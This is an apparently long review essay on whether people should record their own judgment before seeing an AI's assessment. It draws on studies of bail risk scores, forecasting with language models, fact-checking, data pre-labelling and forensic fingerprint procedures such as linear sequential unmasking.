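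At least 17 people who had judged the case correctly gave up their answer when they saw the wrong rating. Few of them can have adopted the AI's rating, since only ten people in the group shown it ended up agreeing with it. Another 32 settled on "medium", which counted as an error but is reasonable for someone who thinks the AI might have information the witnesses don't.

Seeing the AI's rating helped in the two cases where the AI was right. In the group that saw the rating first, 63% judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of the people who judged without it. Agudo and colleagues don't report how well the group that judged first did on these cases after seeing the rating, so the experiment can't show which order was more accurate overall.

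In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 in nine cases with clearer evidence. The AI was wrong in three of them. When it was wrong and the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who hadn't seen its rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, while people who had seen it answered 28. When it was wrong and the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 without the rating and 71 with it. Correct ratings moved people only two to four points in the right direction, probably because the evidence was so clear that their judgments had little room to improve.

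Judging first again didn't visibly protect people from the AI's wrong ratings. After seeing them, 31% of the judge-first group got all three of those cases right, compared with 30% of the other group. Agudo and colleagues still recommend that people judge first and the AI give a second opinion, but with someone else settling disagreements, because people often abandoned a correct first judgment after seeing the AI's wrong rating.

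### Predicting who will be arrested again

Courts more often use scores to predict behaviour than to judge guilt. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had 1,156 online workers read short profiles of 40 US defendants and estimate the chance that each would miss court or face a new arrest before trial. Another 732 people estimated whether borrowers would default on loans. The researchers scored each estimate as 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect prediction got 1 and a guess of 50% always got 0.75.

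| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Concurrent display | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Human-first order, first estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Human-first order, final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Green and Chen tried five ways of using the algorithm. People did best when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, though they still did worse than the algorithm alone. For defendants, this order closed about 60% of the gap between people alone and the algorithm, while showing the algorithm's estimate from the start closed 46%. The difference between the two was just significant (p = 0.041 for defendants and 0.019 for loans). However, the tests seem to have treated each person's 40 estimates as unrelated, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

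People made their first estimates without seeing the algorithm's answer for that case, yet these estimates were clearly better than those of people who worked alone throughout. Green and Chen think the participants learned from the algorithm's answers on earlier cases. If so, comparing the two procedures on a single case would miss part of the benefit, and a first answer would no longer reflect purely unaided judgment once someone had used the system for a while.

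Answering first may also have reduced racial bias in how people used the algorithm. When people saw the algorithm's estimate while making their own, they deviated from it in a harsher direction for black defendants than for white ones, by 2.3 percentage points on average. When they answered first, the gap was 0.6 points. Green and Chen report an even larger reduction in the racial gap in how strongly the algorithm influenced estimates. However, they measured influence from each person's own first estimate in the group that answered first and from other people's average in the other group, so those figures aren't directly comparable.

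Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, found no such advantage. Their 531 online workers predicted whether people sentenced in Pennsylvania would be arrested again within three years. For 25 cases, about half the workers saw the algorithm's estimate with the profile, while the rest answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise. The two groups were nearly equal in accuracy. Those who answered first ended up closer to the algorithm's estimates, whereas anchoring would have brought the other group closer.

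*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* disputes this reading. Its reanalysis of the same data found that a rational decision-maker's expected baseline score was slightly higher in the concurrent group, so equal accuracy meant that this group had done less well relative to its baseline. By this measure, people who answered first relied on the algorithm more appropriately. The disputed difference is small, and the two experiments together suggest that answering first does little harm to lay predictions and may help slightly.

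People who answered before seeing the score spent 14.9 minutes on the survey's 40 cases, compared with 11.4 minutes for the others. The difference is about eight seconds for each case they answered twice. Most participants spent only about ten seconds on a typical case, so these times are a poor guide to how long a judge would need.

### Judges with and without a score

Field trials have studied judges' real decisions, but they compare giving judges a score with giving them none, so they can't show whether judges should see the score before or after deciding.

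In Dane County, researchers randomly made the PSA available at half of first hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In Utah, they assigned defendants at random, so that the judge either got the PSA with the file or never saw it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from 1,891 Dane County cases, and Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 cases from Utah. Their published figures give these rates of agreement with the PSA's recommendation:

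| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Judge did not see the PSA | 70% | 42% |
| Judge saw the PSA | 76% | 48% |

The score raised agreement by about six percentage points in both places, but most of the agreement would have occurred without it. In Utah, the judges were much harsher than the PSA. Of the people it would have recommended releasing without cash bail, judges released about 20% when they didn't see the score and about 28% when they did.

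These modest changes didn't improve results in Dane County. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that 28% of cases with the score involved a new offence before the case ended, compared with 27% without it. They also found no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) cites a Virginia study with similar results, in which judges' adoption of a risk tool changed neither incarceration nor crime rates.

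Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. The PSA seemed poor at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, and bail seemed to have little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another. If that is right, changing when commissioners see the score could do little to reduce crime or missed court dates.

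The trials may also understate a score's influence. The same judges decided cases with and without scores, and if they learned from the scores, as Green and Chen's participants seem to have done, some of that learning would have affected their decisions in the cases without them.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A judge can mistakenly release someone who goes on to offend or hold someone who wouldn't have, but only the first mistake is visible. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes they can observe. Cash bail complicates this, since some defendants pay it and go free.

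Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can still reveal whether a score reduces the total number of mistakes. Suppose that a trial has 1,000 defendants in each group:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, new arrest | 140 | 125 |
| Released, no new arrest | 560 | 555 |
| Held | 300 | 320 |

With the score, judges release 15 fewer people who are arrested again and five fewer who stay out of trouble. Random assignment means that both groups started with about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released, so judges using the score must have wrongly held about five more of them. Total mistakes fall by ten, although nobody knows how many of the people held would have offended. If wrongly holding someone is three times as bad as wrongly releasing someone, the two changes cancel out.

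When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to the Dane County data, they found no significant improvement in the commissioners' decisions. The same method could compare judges who see the score from the start with judges who decide first. But it can't show whether an individual decision was right. If a judge records "release", sees a high score and switches to detention, no later event will reveal whether the switch was correct.

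New arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime. Police don't catch everyone who offends, and they may watch some groups more closely than others. Changing when judges see the score could therefore make them better at predicting who will be arrested without making them better at predicting who will commit a crime.

### What a judge weighs besides risk

Even a perfect prediction wouldn't determine the right decision. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of a new arrest if released without bail. Bail would reduce the chance to 10% for the first and leave it at 40% for the second. They get the same risk score, but bail makes sense only for the first. Imai and colleagues argue that judges need estimates of what would happen under each decision, and a view of how much harm bail and detention do.

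Judges also consider matters that have little to do with risk. Fogliato and colleagues examined real sentencing decisions and found that incarceration depended on the seriousness of the crime as well as the chance of a new arrest. A judge who departs from a score may accept its estimate of risk but still think jail would be unjust, so it would be a mistake to count every departure as underreliance.

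A score might make decisions worse while making predictions better. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), Green and Chen warn that seeing a score may lead officials to care more about reducing risk and less about other goals. Recording a decision first might guard against this, provided that judges write down what they weighed, because a probability alone would leave out those other goals.

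Recording only the decision would also leave out too much. Participants in Fogliato and colleagues' study often predicted a new arrest even when they estimated its probability at well below 50%. Someone reading only their yes-or-no answers would have misjudged how risky they thought the person was. A useful first record would therefore include the estimated risk, the provisional decision and the reasons for it.

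### Should courts require a first judgment?

The best argument for requiring judges to record a decision before seeing the score is that it would make the score's influence visible. Green and Chen describe *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a notice of the limitations of the COMPAS risk tool and told courts to use discretion with each defendant's score. An appeal court can't tell from a notice whether a judge did so. If the judge had recorded a decision and reasons beforehand, the appeal court could see whether the score changed the outcome, and a defence lawyer could challenge the change. This argument holds even if deciding first doesn't make decisions more accurate.

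The main worry is that judges would become attached to their first decision. In the lay experiments, people who estimated a probability first were willing to move towards the algorithm, which is somewhat reassuring. But Fogliato and colleagues found that people rarely reversed their yes-or-no predictions, and a decision to release or hold someone is more like a yes-or-no prediction than a probability estimate. A judge also has more at stake than an online worker. If a reversal gives the defendant grounds for appeal, the judge may find it easier not to reconsider.

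Requiring a first judgment could also preserve unequal treatment. One argument for risk scores is that judges differ. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that stricter judges don't concentrate on high-risk defendants or apply a consistent threshold. If judges start from their own views and move only partway toward the score, similar defendants may still get different decisions. Showing the score first would probably make decisions more alike, but those decisions would also share the score's errors.

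The extra time would matter most at busy hearings, where lawyers might want to argue again after seeing the score. In a system like Utah's, the judge would mainly have to fill in one more form.

The procedures that researchers describe in Dane County, Utah and Catalonia don't require decision-makers to commit to a judgment before seeing the score. Some jurisdictions require written reasons, but only from judges who depart from the score. Green and Chen describe this as treating the algorithm's prediction as the default. Under that rule, a judge who would have released someone but follows a recommendation to hold them doesn't have to give reasons.

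## Forecasting and content review

Forecasters eventually find out whether the event happened, whereas a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether release would have been safe. Forecasts are also numbers, so an organisation can combine a person's forecast with an AI's without showing either forecaster the other's.

### Averaging a person's forecast with an AI's

Suppose a person gives a 40% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by June, and an AI gives 80%. Forecasters usually measure error as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the cut happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average over many questions is the *Brier score*, and lower is better.

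| | Forecast | Error if rates are cut | Error if they aren't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| AI | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Mean of the two errors | | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average of the two forecasts | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Whatever the outcome, the averaged forecast's error is 0.04 lower than the mean of the two forecasts' errors. For any two forecasts, this reduction is their squared difference divided by four (here, 0.4² ÷ 4). *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) describes the general rule that the error of an averaged forecast equals the mean error of the individual forecasts minus a term for how much they differ.

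The person should forecast without seeing the AI's number. If they would have said 40% alone but moved to 60% after seeing the AI's 80%, averaging that with the AI's forecast would give 70%, and the AI would have three quarters of the weight instead of half.

Averaging does at least as well as picking one of the two forecasts at random, but the organisation could instead use the forecaster with the better record. The average beats the better forecaster only if the gap between their Brier scores is less than half the mean squared difference between their forecasts. Suppose the AI scores 0.15, the person scores 0.18 and their forecasts typically differ by 30 percentage points. Averaging helps because the gap of 0.03 is below the limit of 0.045 (0.3² ÷ 2). If the person scored 0.22, the average would do worse than the AI alone. Giving the weaker forecaster a small weight can still help if the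 gap is below the full mean squared difference, here 0.09.

### Do human forecasts still add anything?

In *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, was more accurate than the average of four models. On the last forecasts for each question, the market price had a Brier score of 0.176 and the model average had a score of 0.219 (lower is better). An equal blend of the two scored 0.189, and a blend with 80% of the weight on the market scored 0.179. These scores imply a mean squared difference of about 0.034 between the market's and the models' forecasts. Because this is less than the 0.043 gap between their Brier scores, no blend would have beaten the market alone.

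*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found the opposite imbalance in a tournament on forecasting the prospects of new ventures. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better alone than when combined with the best human. But nobody knows in advance which forecaster will be best, so this is a hard benchmark for any combination to beat.

Skilled forecasters and the best AI systems now seem to be about equally accurate. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

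The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared current AI systems with superforecasts collected in 2024. Good Judgment has a stake because superforecasters are its business, but the institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus comparison doesn't rely on an old baseline.

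When people and AI forecast equally well, independent human forecasts are still worth collecting, because the average of two equally accurate forecasters beats both unless they always give the same number. But ordinary forecasters may be less accurate than AI. A pilot study in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) found that people without AI did worse than four models, with an average Brier score of 0.147 compared with 0.055. With that gap, averaging the two equally would beat the models only if people's forecasts typically differed from the models' by more than 43 percentage points.

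Less accurate people may still improve a larger group because they make more varied mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes research by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of two to 16 people and language models outperformed groups of only people or only models.

People whose organisation has just adopted an AI may not know how accurate it is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a person who doesn't know this can still be sure of gaining from the AI's forecasts. If the AI's errors tend to go in the opposite direction from the person's, a cautious rule guarantees an improvement as long as the AI's forecasts have some minimum relationship to the truth. If the errors go in the same direction, the guarantee holds only when the AI is informative enough, and the person's own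 forecasts noisy enough, to outweigh the overlap in their errors.

Byun and Wilder found that people's and language models' errors ran in the same direction. Telling a model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove it. The problem shrinks as questions resolve, because once an organisation knows how the two sets of forecasts relate to the truth, it can benefit from any new information in the AI's forecasts. This is another reason to record people's forecasts before they see the AI's.

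### What happens when people see the AI's forecast

Language models can make individual forecasters more accurate. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave people one of two assistants, one designed to give good forecasting advice and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both groups were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that gave no specific forecasts. But the study compared only assistants, so it can't show whether people should make their own forecast first.

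Ming's pilot offers a hint about that, and it isn't encouraging. Fourteen teams of three used a language model, though each member entered their own forecast. Ming then sorted these people by how they had worked:

| | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check a prior guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |

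The people who checked a prior guess came closest to the human-first order, and they scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. Ming's notes suggest they used the model to confirm their reasoning rather than to challenge it. But there were only nine of them, they chose their own way of working, and Ming classified them afterwards. People who look for confirmation may forecast badly in any order, so the result is weak evidence against guessing first, though it is a warning about how people use an AI after they guess.

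Seeing the same AI forecast also narrows a group's range of opinion. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people made a forecast, saw advice and then made a final forecast. When their only adviser was a system called the "enterprise AI", they gave its forecast a weight of 0.65. When they saw two AI forecasts, they gave their own first forecast a weight of 0.35. If three people start at 20%, 40% and 60%, and each gives an AI's forecast of 80% a weight of 0.65, they end up at 59%, 66% and 73%. Their range shrinks from 40 points to 14.

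The group's average is now 66%, which the organisation could have calculated from the original forecasts by giving the AI the same weight. If it records only the final forecasts, it can't see how much people originally disagreed or try a different weight. The three people also now share most of the AI's error, and adding more people won't cancel it. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but the crowd less accurate.

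Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for such an influence on Metaculus. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the community's forecast shortly before the launch with the one about three months later. The community had moved towards forecasts that three language models made in 2025, but movement towards the truth explained most of this. After accounting for it, the community moved only 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points that separated them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 points away to 0.7 points towards.

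This doesn't show that opinion stayed diverse. Few forecasters can have been relying on ChatGPT three months after the launch. Spiro also found no change in variance, but measured how much the community's forecasts varied from one question to another. If opinion had narrowed, individuals would differ less on the same question.

Consulting several AIs may not restore much diversity either. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the three models' errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Averaging three equally good forecasts reduces their squared error by about 15% when the correlation is 0.77 and by about 53% when it is 0.2. Some of the correlation comes from the unpredictability of events rather than shared bias. If two forecasters correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors are identical whichever way it lands.

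### Delphi rounds

The *Delphi method*, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, lets forecasters learn from each other after they have committed to a first answer:

1. Each person writes down a forecast and the reasons for it, without seeing anyone else's.
2. A facilitator circulates the forecasts and reasons without names.
3. Everyone privately revises or keeps their forecast, sometimes over several rounds.
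4. The facilitator combines the final forecasts, often by taking the median.

The second step can include an AI's forecast as one more unnamed entry. If five people forecast 15%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 60% and the AI forecasts 70%, they see two high forecasts, each with reasons they can examine. Hiding the source stops them from deferring to the AI or dismissing it just because it is an AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also hid the source in its mixed discussions, where people read arguments by language models without being told who or what wrote them.

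Seeing other people's answers doesn't always help. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) cites research showing that social influence often makes groups less accurate, though it can help when people are connected in a decentralised network. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), which tested deliberation between language models, cites evidence that structured deliberation improves the forecasts of human experts.

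Deliberation among AI forecasters seems to help when they have different things to contribute. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that deliberation improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of identical ones, and that giving each forecaster different evidence prevented herding. In a group of humans and AIs, a facilitator could likewise ask people to look for evidence the AI hasn't used.

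A market mixes human and AI opinions continuously, without a blinded first round. Chakravorti and colleagues had people trade alongside software agents on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The agents had learned from 402 earlier replications. People had the full papers, $25 for each market and 12 hours to trade, and both people and agents could respond to the current price. The mixed markets did as well as or better than agent-only markets in four of six fields, but worse in marketing and education. Each field had only five studies, so the differences between fields mean little.

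### When to show fact-checkers the AI's assessment

Content review usually requires a decision, such as whether a claim is false or a post breaks a rule. An organisation can choose which cases human reviewers see with an AI's assessment and which the AI decides alone. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) presents a way to make that choice without testing every possible arrangement. The researchers tried it in an online fact-checking experiment, using statements based on Wikipedia.

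The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers calibrated its assessments so that about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true really were true. They then showed each of 1,501 people 30 statements with the AI's probabilities, and measured how often people were right at each probability level. Participants could search the web and earned money for accuracy.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone correct | People shown the probability correct |
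|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when the AI's probability was between about 33% and 69%, and worse when it was more confident. This suggests letting the AI decide the cases where it is confident and leaving the rest to people. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI arrived at it or which other cases they receive. If so, one curve can predict the results of any such policy.

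The researchers tested the predictions with about 2,000 new participants, and all were within 1.6 percentage points of the results:

| Policy | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
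| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the work between people and the AI raised accuracy more than showing people the AI's assessment did. Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing reviewers its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, which was not significant. Reviewers in such a system could work without AI help and lose almost no accuracy, which also avoids the question of whether the person or the AI should answer first.

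The experiment didn't test the human-first order. Agarwal and colleagues argue that collecting people's judgments and combining them with the AI's would add little, because the best statistical rule they found for doing so reached 75.3%. But that rule used judgments people had made after seeing the AI's probability. It could correct for how far the AI had moved those judgments, but not recover evidence people had never looked for.

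People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. The effect on the quality of their own evidence was negligible overall, but on statements the AI confidently rated false, judgments based on that evidence alone would have been right 2.7 percentage points less often. Judging a statement before seeing the AI's answer might therefore help most when the AI confidently rates a true statement false.

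Participants also trusted their own evidence too much. They were wrong about 16% of the statements they called definitely true and 29% of those they called definitely false. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave the AI would have added only 0.1. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, gave the AI too little weight. Asking overconfident reviewers to write down their answer first won't by itself make them less sure of it.

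People have less to add when models are newer. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol with web search would classify 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own. Leaving its uncertain cases to people would raise this to 86.7%. If people made every decision after seeing its assessment, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions are based on how participants behaved in 2024, and people might learn to trust a better model more.

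### Answering first as practice

Even if answering first doesn't improve today's decision, it might help reviewers keep the skill to judge claims alone. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, reports a test of this with 552 US adults who practised on ten health claims. The study randomly assigned them to three groups:

- Answer-first AI gave its verdict and explanation before people recorded a judgment.
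- Evidence-first AI showed the evidence and required a first judgment before revealing its verdict.
- Source practice had people work with sources without AI.

After a median of eight days, 474 people returned and judged 16 new claims using cards that summarised the evidence, without an AI answer. The study detected no advantage for the evidence-first group over the answer-first group. The odds of a correct answer were an estimated 21% lower in the evidence-first group (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). If 70% of the answer-first group's judgments were correct, that would correspond to about 65% in the evidence-first group, with a plausible range from 59% to 70%. A large benefit from this version of evidence-first practice looks unlikely, but the study couldn't establish that the two groups' accuracy differed by less than five percentage points.

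Trattner points out that the comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the groups also differed in whether people committed to a first judgment, whether they could revise it and how much feedback they received. Any of these could have affected learning and hidden an effect of seeing the verdict later. A cleaner test would give both groups the same evidence, the same verdict and two chances to answer, but show the verdict to one group before the first answer and to the other between the two answers.

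The AI's verdicts were also always correct, so participants got no practice catching its mistakes. Because every group practised, the study can't show whether anyone gained or lost skill.

During the first session, people judged four more claims with the AI and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in the answer-first group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the evidence-first group. The drop looks like dependence on the AI, though fatigue or practice could also have affected it because the unaided claims always came last.

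### Labels that are already filled in

Data annotators, who label examples for training or testing software, often start from a model's label. This is called pre-labelling. It is a form of concurrent display if the annotator reads the item first, and of the AI-first order if they read the label first. Pre-labelling saves time when most labels are right, because the annotator only has to confirm them. Content moderators are in a similar position when a post arrives marked "probable hate speech", even apart from the effects of filtering the queue. They know from the mark which rule to check, and may overlook a different rule that the post breaks.

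Trattner cites an experiment in which DeVerna and colleagues found that a language model's imperfect fact-checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

Pre-labelling can also inflate a model's measured accuracy when an organisation uses the finished labels to evaluate it. Suppose a model labels 1,000 posts and gets 900 right. Annotators who see its labels correct 60 of the 100 mistakes and accept the other 40. The model now matches the finished labels on 940 posts, so it appears to be 94% accurate when the true figure is 90%. A second annotator who sees the same labels may not reveal the problem, because both annotators may accept the same mistakes.

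When people label statements without seeing a model's answers, comparing their labels with those answers can expose errors in either. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the human labels and found that 12 of the labels were wrong or ambiguous. If the annotators had started from the model's answers, many of the disagreements might never have appeared.

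An organisation can keep pre-labelling most posts with a model and have annotators label a random sample without seeing the model's labels. With 200 posts in the sample and careful annotators, it could estimate the model's accuracy to within about four percentage points. If other annotators labelled the same posts with the model's labels visible, the organisation could see how often those labels change people's answers and whether the changes make the answers more accurate.

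## Taking and protecting the first judgment

A content reviewer who clicks "acceptable" on every post just to see the model's label has answered first but hasn't judged anything. Having the person answer first works only if the first entry is a real judgment, the AI's answer hasn't influenced it, and nobody can change it later without being noticed.

### What the person should record

A yes-or-no answer is the quickest to give, but it hides most changes of mind. A radiologist who puts the chance of a nodule at 10%, sees the AI's score and moves to 45% may answer "no" both times, so the record would show no influence. Recording a probability captures the change, and it lets the hospital check later whether nodules turn up in about 20% of the films the radiologist rated at 20%.

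A probability doesn't replace the decision, because two radiologists who both estimate 20% may disagree about whether the patient needs a CT scan. It also doesn't show how good the evidence is. A forecaster might say 50% after hours of research or because they know nothing about the question. A separate confidence rating can distinguish these cases if it measures something specific, such as whether the image was clear enough to judge.

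Written reasons take longest, but they give people something to check the AI's answer against. One sentence is usually enough. If the task is to find something, people should also mark where it is. Otherwise they can be credited with finding something they missed, as in Kunar's mammogram experiment.

The software should then lock the entry by saving it, with the time, in a field that nobody can overwrite. People can still change their minds, but the new answer goes in a new field. The software should lock the person's answers for the whole case before it shows any of the AI's. If a form lists 33 possible findings and the software reveals the AI's answer to each one in turn, the first few answers could influence how the person judges the rest.

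### The crime-scene print before the suspect's

Forensic science has the most fully developed procedure for protecting a first judgment, partly because of the case of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. After the Madrid train bombings, FBI examiners said they were "100%" certain that a fingerprint from the investigation was Mayfield's, but they were wrong. *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) reports that the first examiner marked seven features in the print, then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's.

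*Linear sequential unmasking* is meant to prevent this kind of circular reasoning:

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene trace alone, records its features and states how confident they are in this analysis.
2. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's sample.
3. The examiner compares the two and may revise the first analysis within set limits, documenting every change.

An earlier version, which Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA evidence in 2008, allowed unlimited changes as long as examiners documented them. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, found this too permissive, because documenting a biased change makes it visible but doesn't remove the bias. They didn't want to ban changes either, since the suspect's sample may alert an examiner to a real oversight. They suggested three possible limits:

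- a cap on the number of changes, perhaps as a share of the whole analysis;
- permission to add features but not to delete them;
- a rule based on confidence, under which examiners can revise tentative judgments, but confident ones need a blind review by a colleague or can't change at all.

Recording confidence can also help identify difficult traces early. If an examiner is unsure about much of a trace, several examiners could analyse it separately and then agree on its features before any of them sees the suspect's sample.

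### How often examiners change their first analysis

Ulery and colleagues tested how much examiners revise when software enforces this sequence but doesn't limit changes. Each of 170 fingerprint examiners received 22 pairs of prints. They marked *minutiae*, the points where ridges end or split, on the crime-scene print before the software revealed the print from a known person.

Examiners added or deleted minutiae in 90.3% of the cases where they identified the person. Only one identification was wrong, and in that case the examiner had added almost all of the matching minutiae after seeing the second print.

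A later change is therefore a poor sign of error by itself. The second print shows examiners where to look again, and some of the features they then find are real. Even when examiners didn't identify anyone, they added features more often if the two prints came from the same person.

These results also show problems with two of the proposed limits. The rule against deletions would have allowed the one wrong identification, because the suspicious changes were mostly additions. A tight cap on changes would have blocked many correct identifications. The confidence rule seems more promising, but Dror and colleagues' letter reports no test of any of the three limits. Ulery and colleagues had no comparison group that saw both prints from the start, so their study can't show whether recording the trace first prevents mistakes.

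Asking for a detailed record may affect the outcome. In a study that required fingerprint examiners to mark features, they judged some crime-scene prints good enough to rule a person out but not to identify anyone. When they compared these with a matching print, they still made an identification 26% of the time. In the researchers' earlier study, which didn't require marking, the figure was 1.8%. Marking features may have led examiners to find more of them, although the two studies could differ in other ways.

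Some fingerprint specialists reject the strict sequence and want to blend analysis and comparison. They have a point, since examiners need to look back and forth between prints to find discrepancies as well as matches. But recording the first analysis doesn't prevent this, though the limits on later changes might.

Those limits are harder to justify when the second piece of information is an AI's answer, which may be better than the person's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians' revisions helped much more often than they hurt, so a cap would mostly have blocked improvements. It makes more sense to keep the separate record and ask for a reason whenever the person's first answer differs from the AI's, whether or not the person changes it. If only changes require a reason, people can avoid giving one by keeping their first answer.

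### What to hide, and until when

Answering first offers little protection if the case file already suggests the answer. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) cites research showing that over 40% of formal requests for fingerprint examination mention the suspect's criminal history, which is irrelevant to whether two prints match.

LSU-E, an expanded version of the procedure, covers all the information in a case and also applies to work without a suspect's sample, such as autopsies. Examiners start with the information that is most relevant, most objective and least likely to push them towards a conclusion. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a pathologist who examines the body before considering anything else.

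Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned this into a worksheet. The user rates each piece of information from 1 to 5 on three scales, and information with high ratings should come later or not at all. They suggest these ratings:

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime-scene sample | 1 | 3 | 1 |
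| Suspect's sample | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rankings from a fingerprint database search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The database rankings are the closest equivalent to an AI's answer, and a search that produces them had suggested Mayfield. Quigley-McBride and colleagues recommend that a second analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates before the main examiner sees them. The examiner would see the rankings and scores only after recording a first analysis, and would have to justify any change of decision. The software still picks every candidate, so this is triage rather than a blinded reading.

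An experiment on facial recognition shows why similarity scores should stay hidden. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches, each shown with a randomly assigned similarity score. They thought the faces with higher scores looked more like the criminal, and 74% identified one of the three as the criminal, although all three were presumably innocent.

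The worksheet's ratings are subjective, and Quigley-McBride and colleagues acknowledge that a universal cut-off score would be hard to set. Someone also has to read the biasing information to rate it, so the worksheet works best if a case manager rather than the examiner does the rating.

For a chest X-ray, the hospital should hide the AI's score, any priority flag based on it and other readers' opinions until the radiologist has answered. The patient's clinical history is a harder choice. It can sway the radiologist, but radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues were more accurate when they had it, so hiding it would make the first judgment worse.

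### Keeping the person's answer from the AI

A second opinion also loses its independence if whoever gives it already knows the first. Dror describes a 2024 ruling in which an Oregon court barred prosecutors from presenting evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions. The second examiner had known those conclusions before starting. A language model's opinion loses its independence in much the same way if the model receives a doctor's diagnosis along with the case.

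Everett and colleagues noticed this problem while reading the transcripts of their trial. The AI received the human-first group's answers along with each case, but it was instructed to complete its own analysis first. To test whether it did, the researchers sampled 58 cases, half from each group, and compared the AI's output with diagnoses from physicians in the human-first group.

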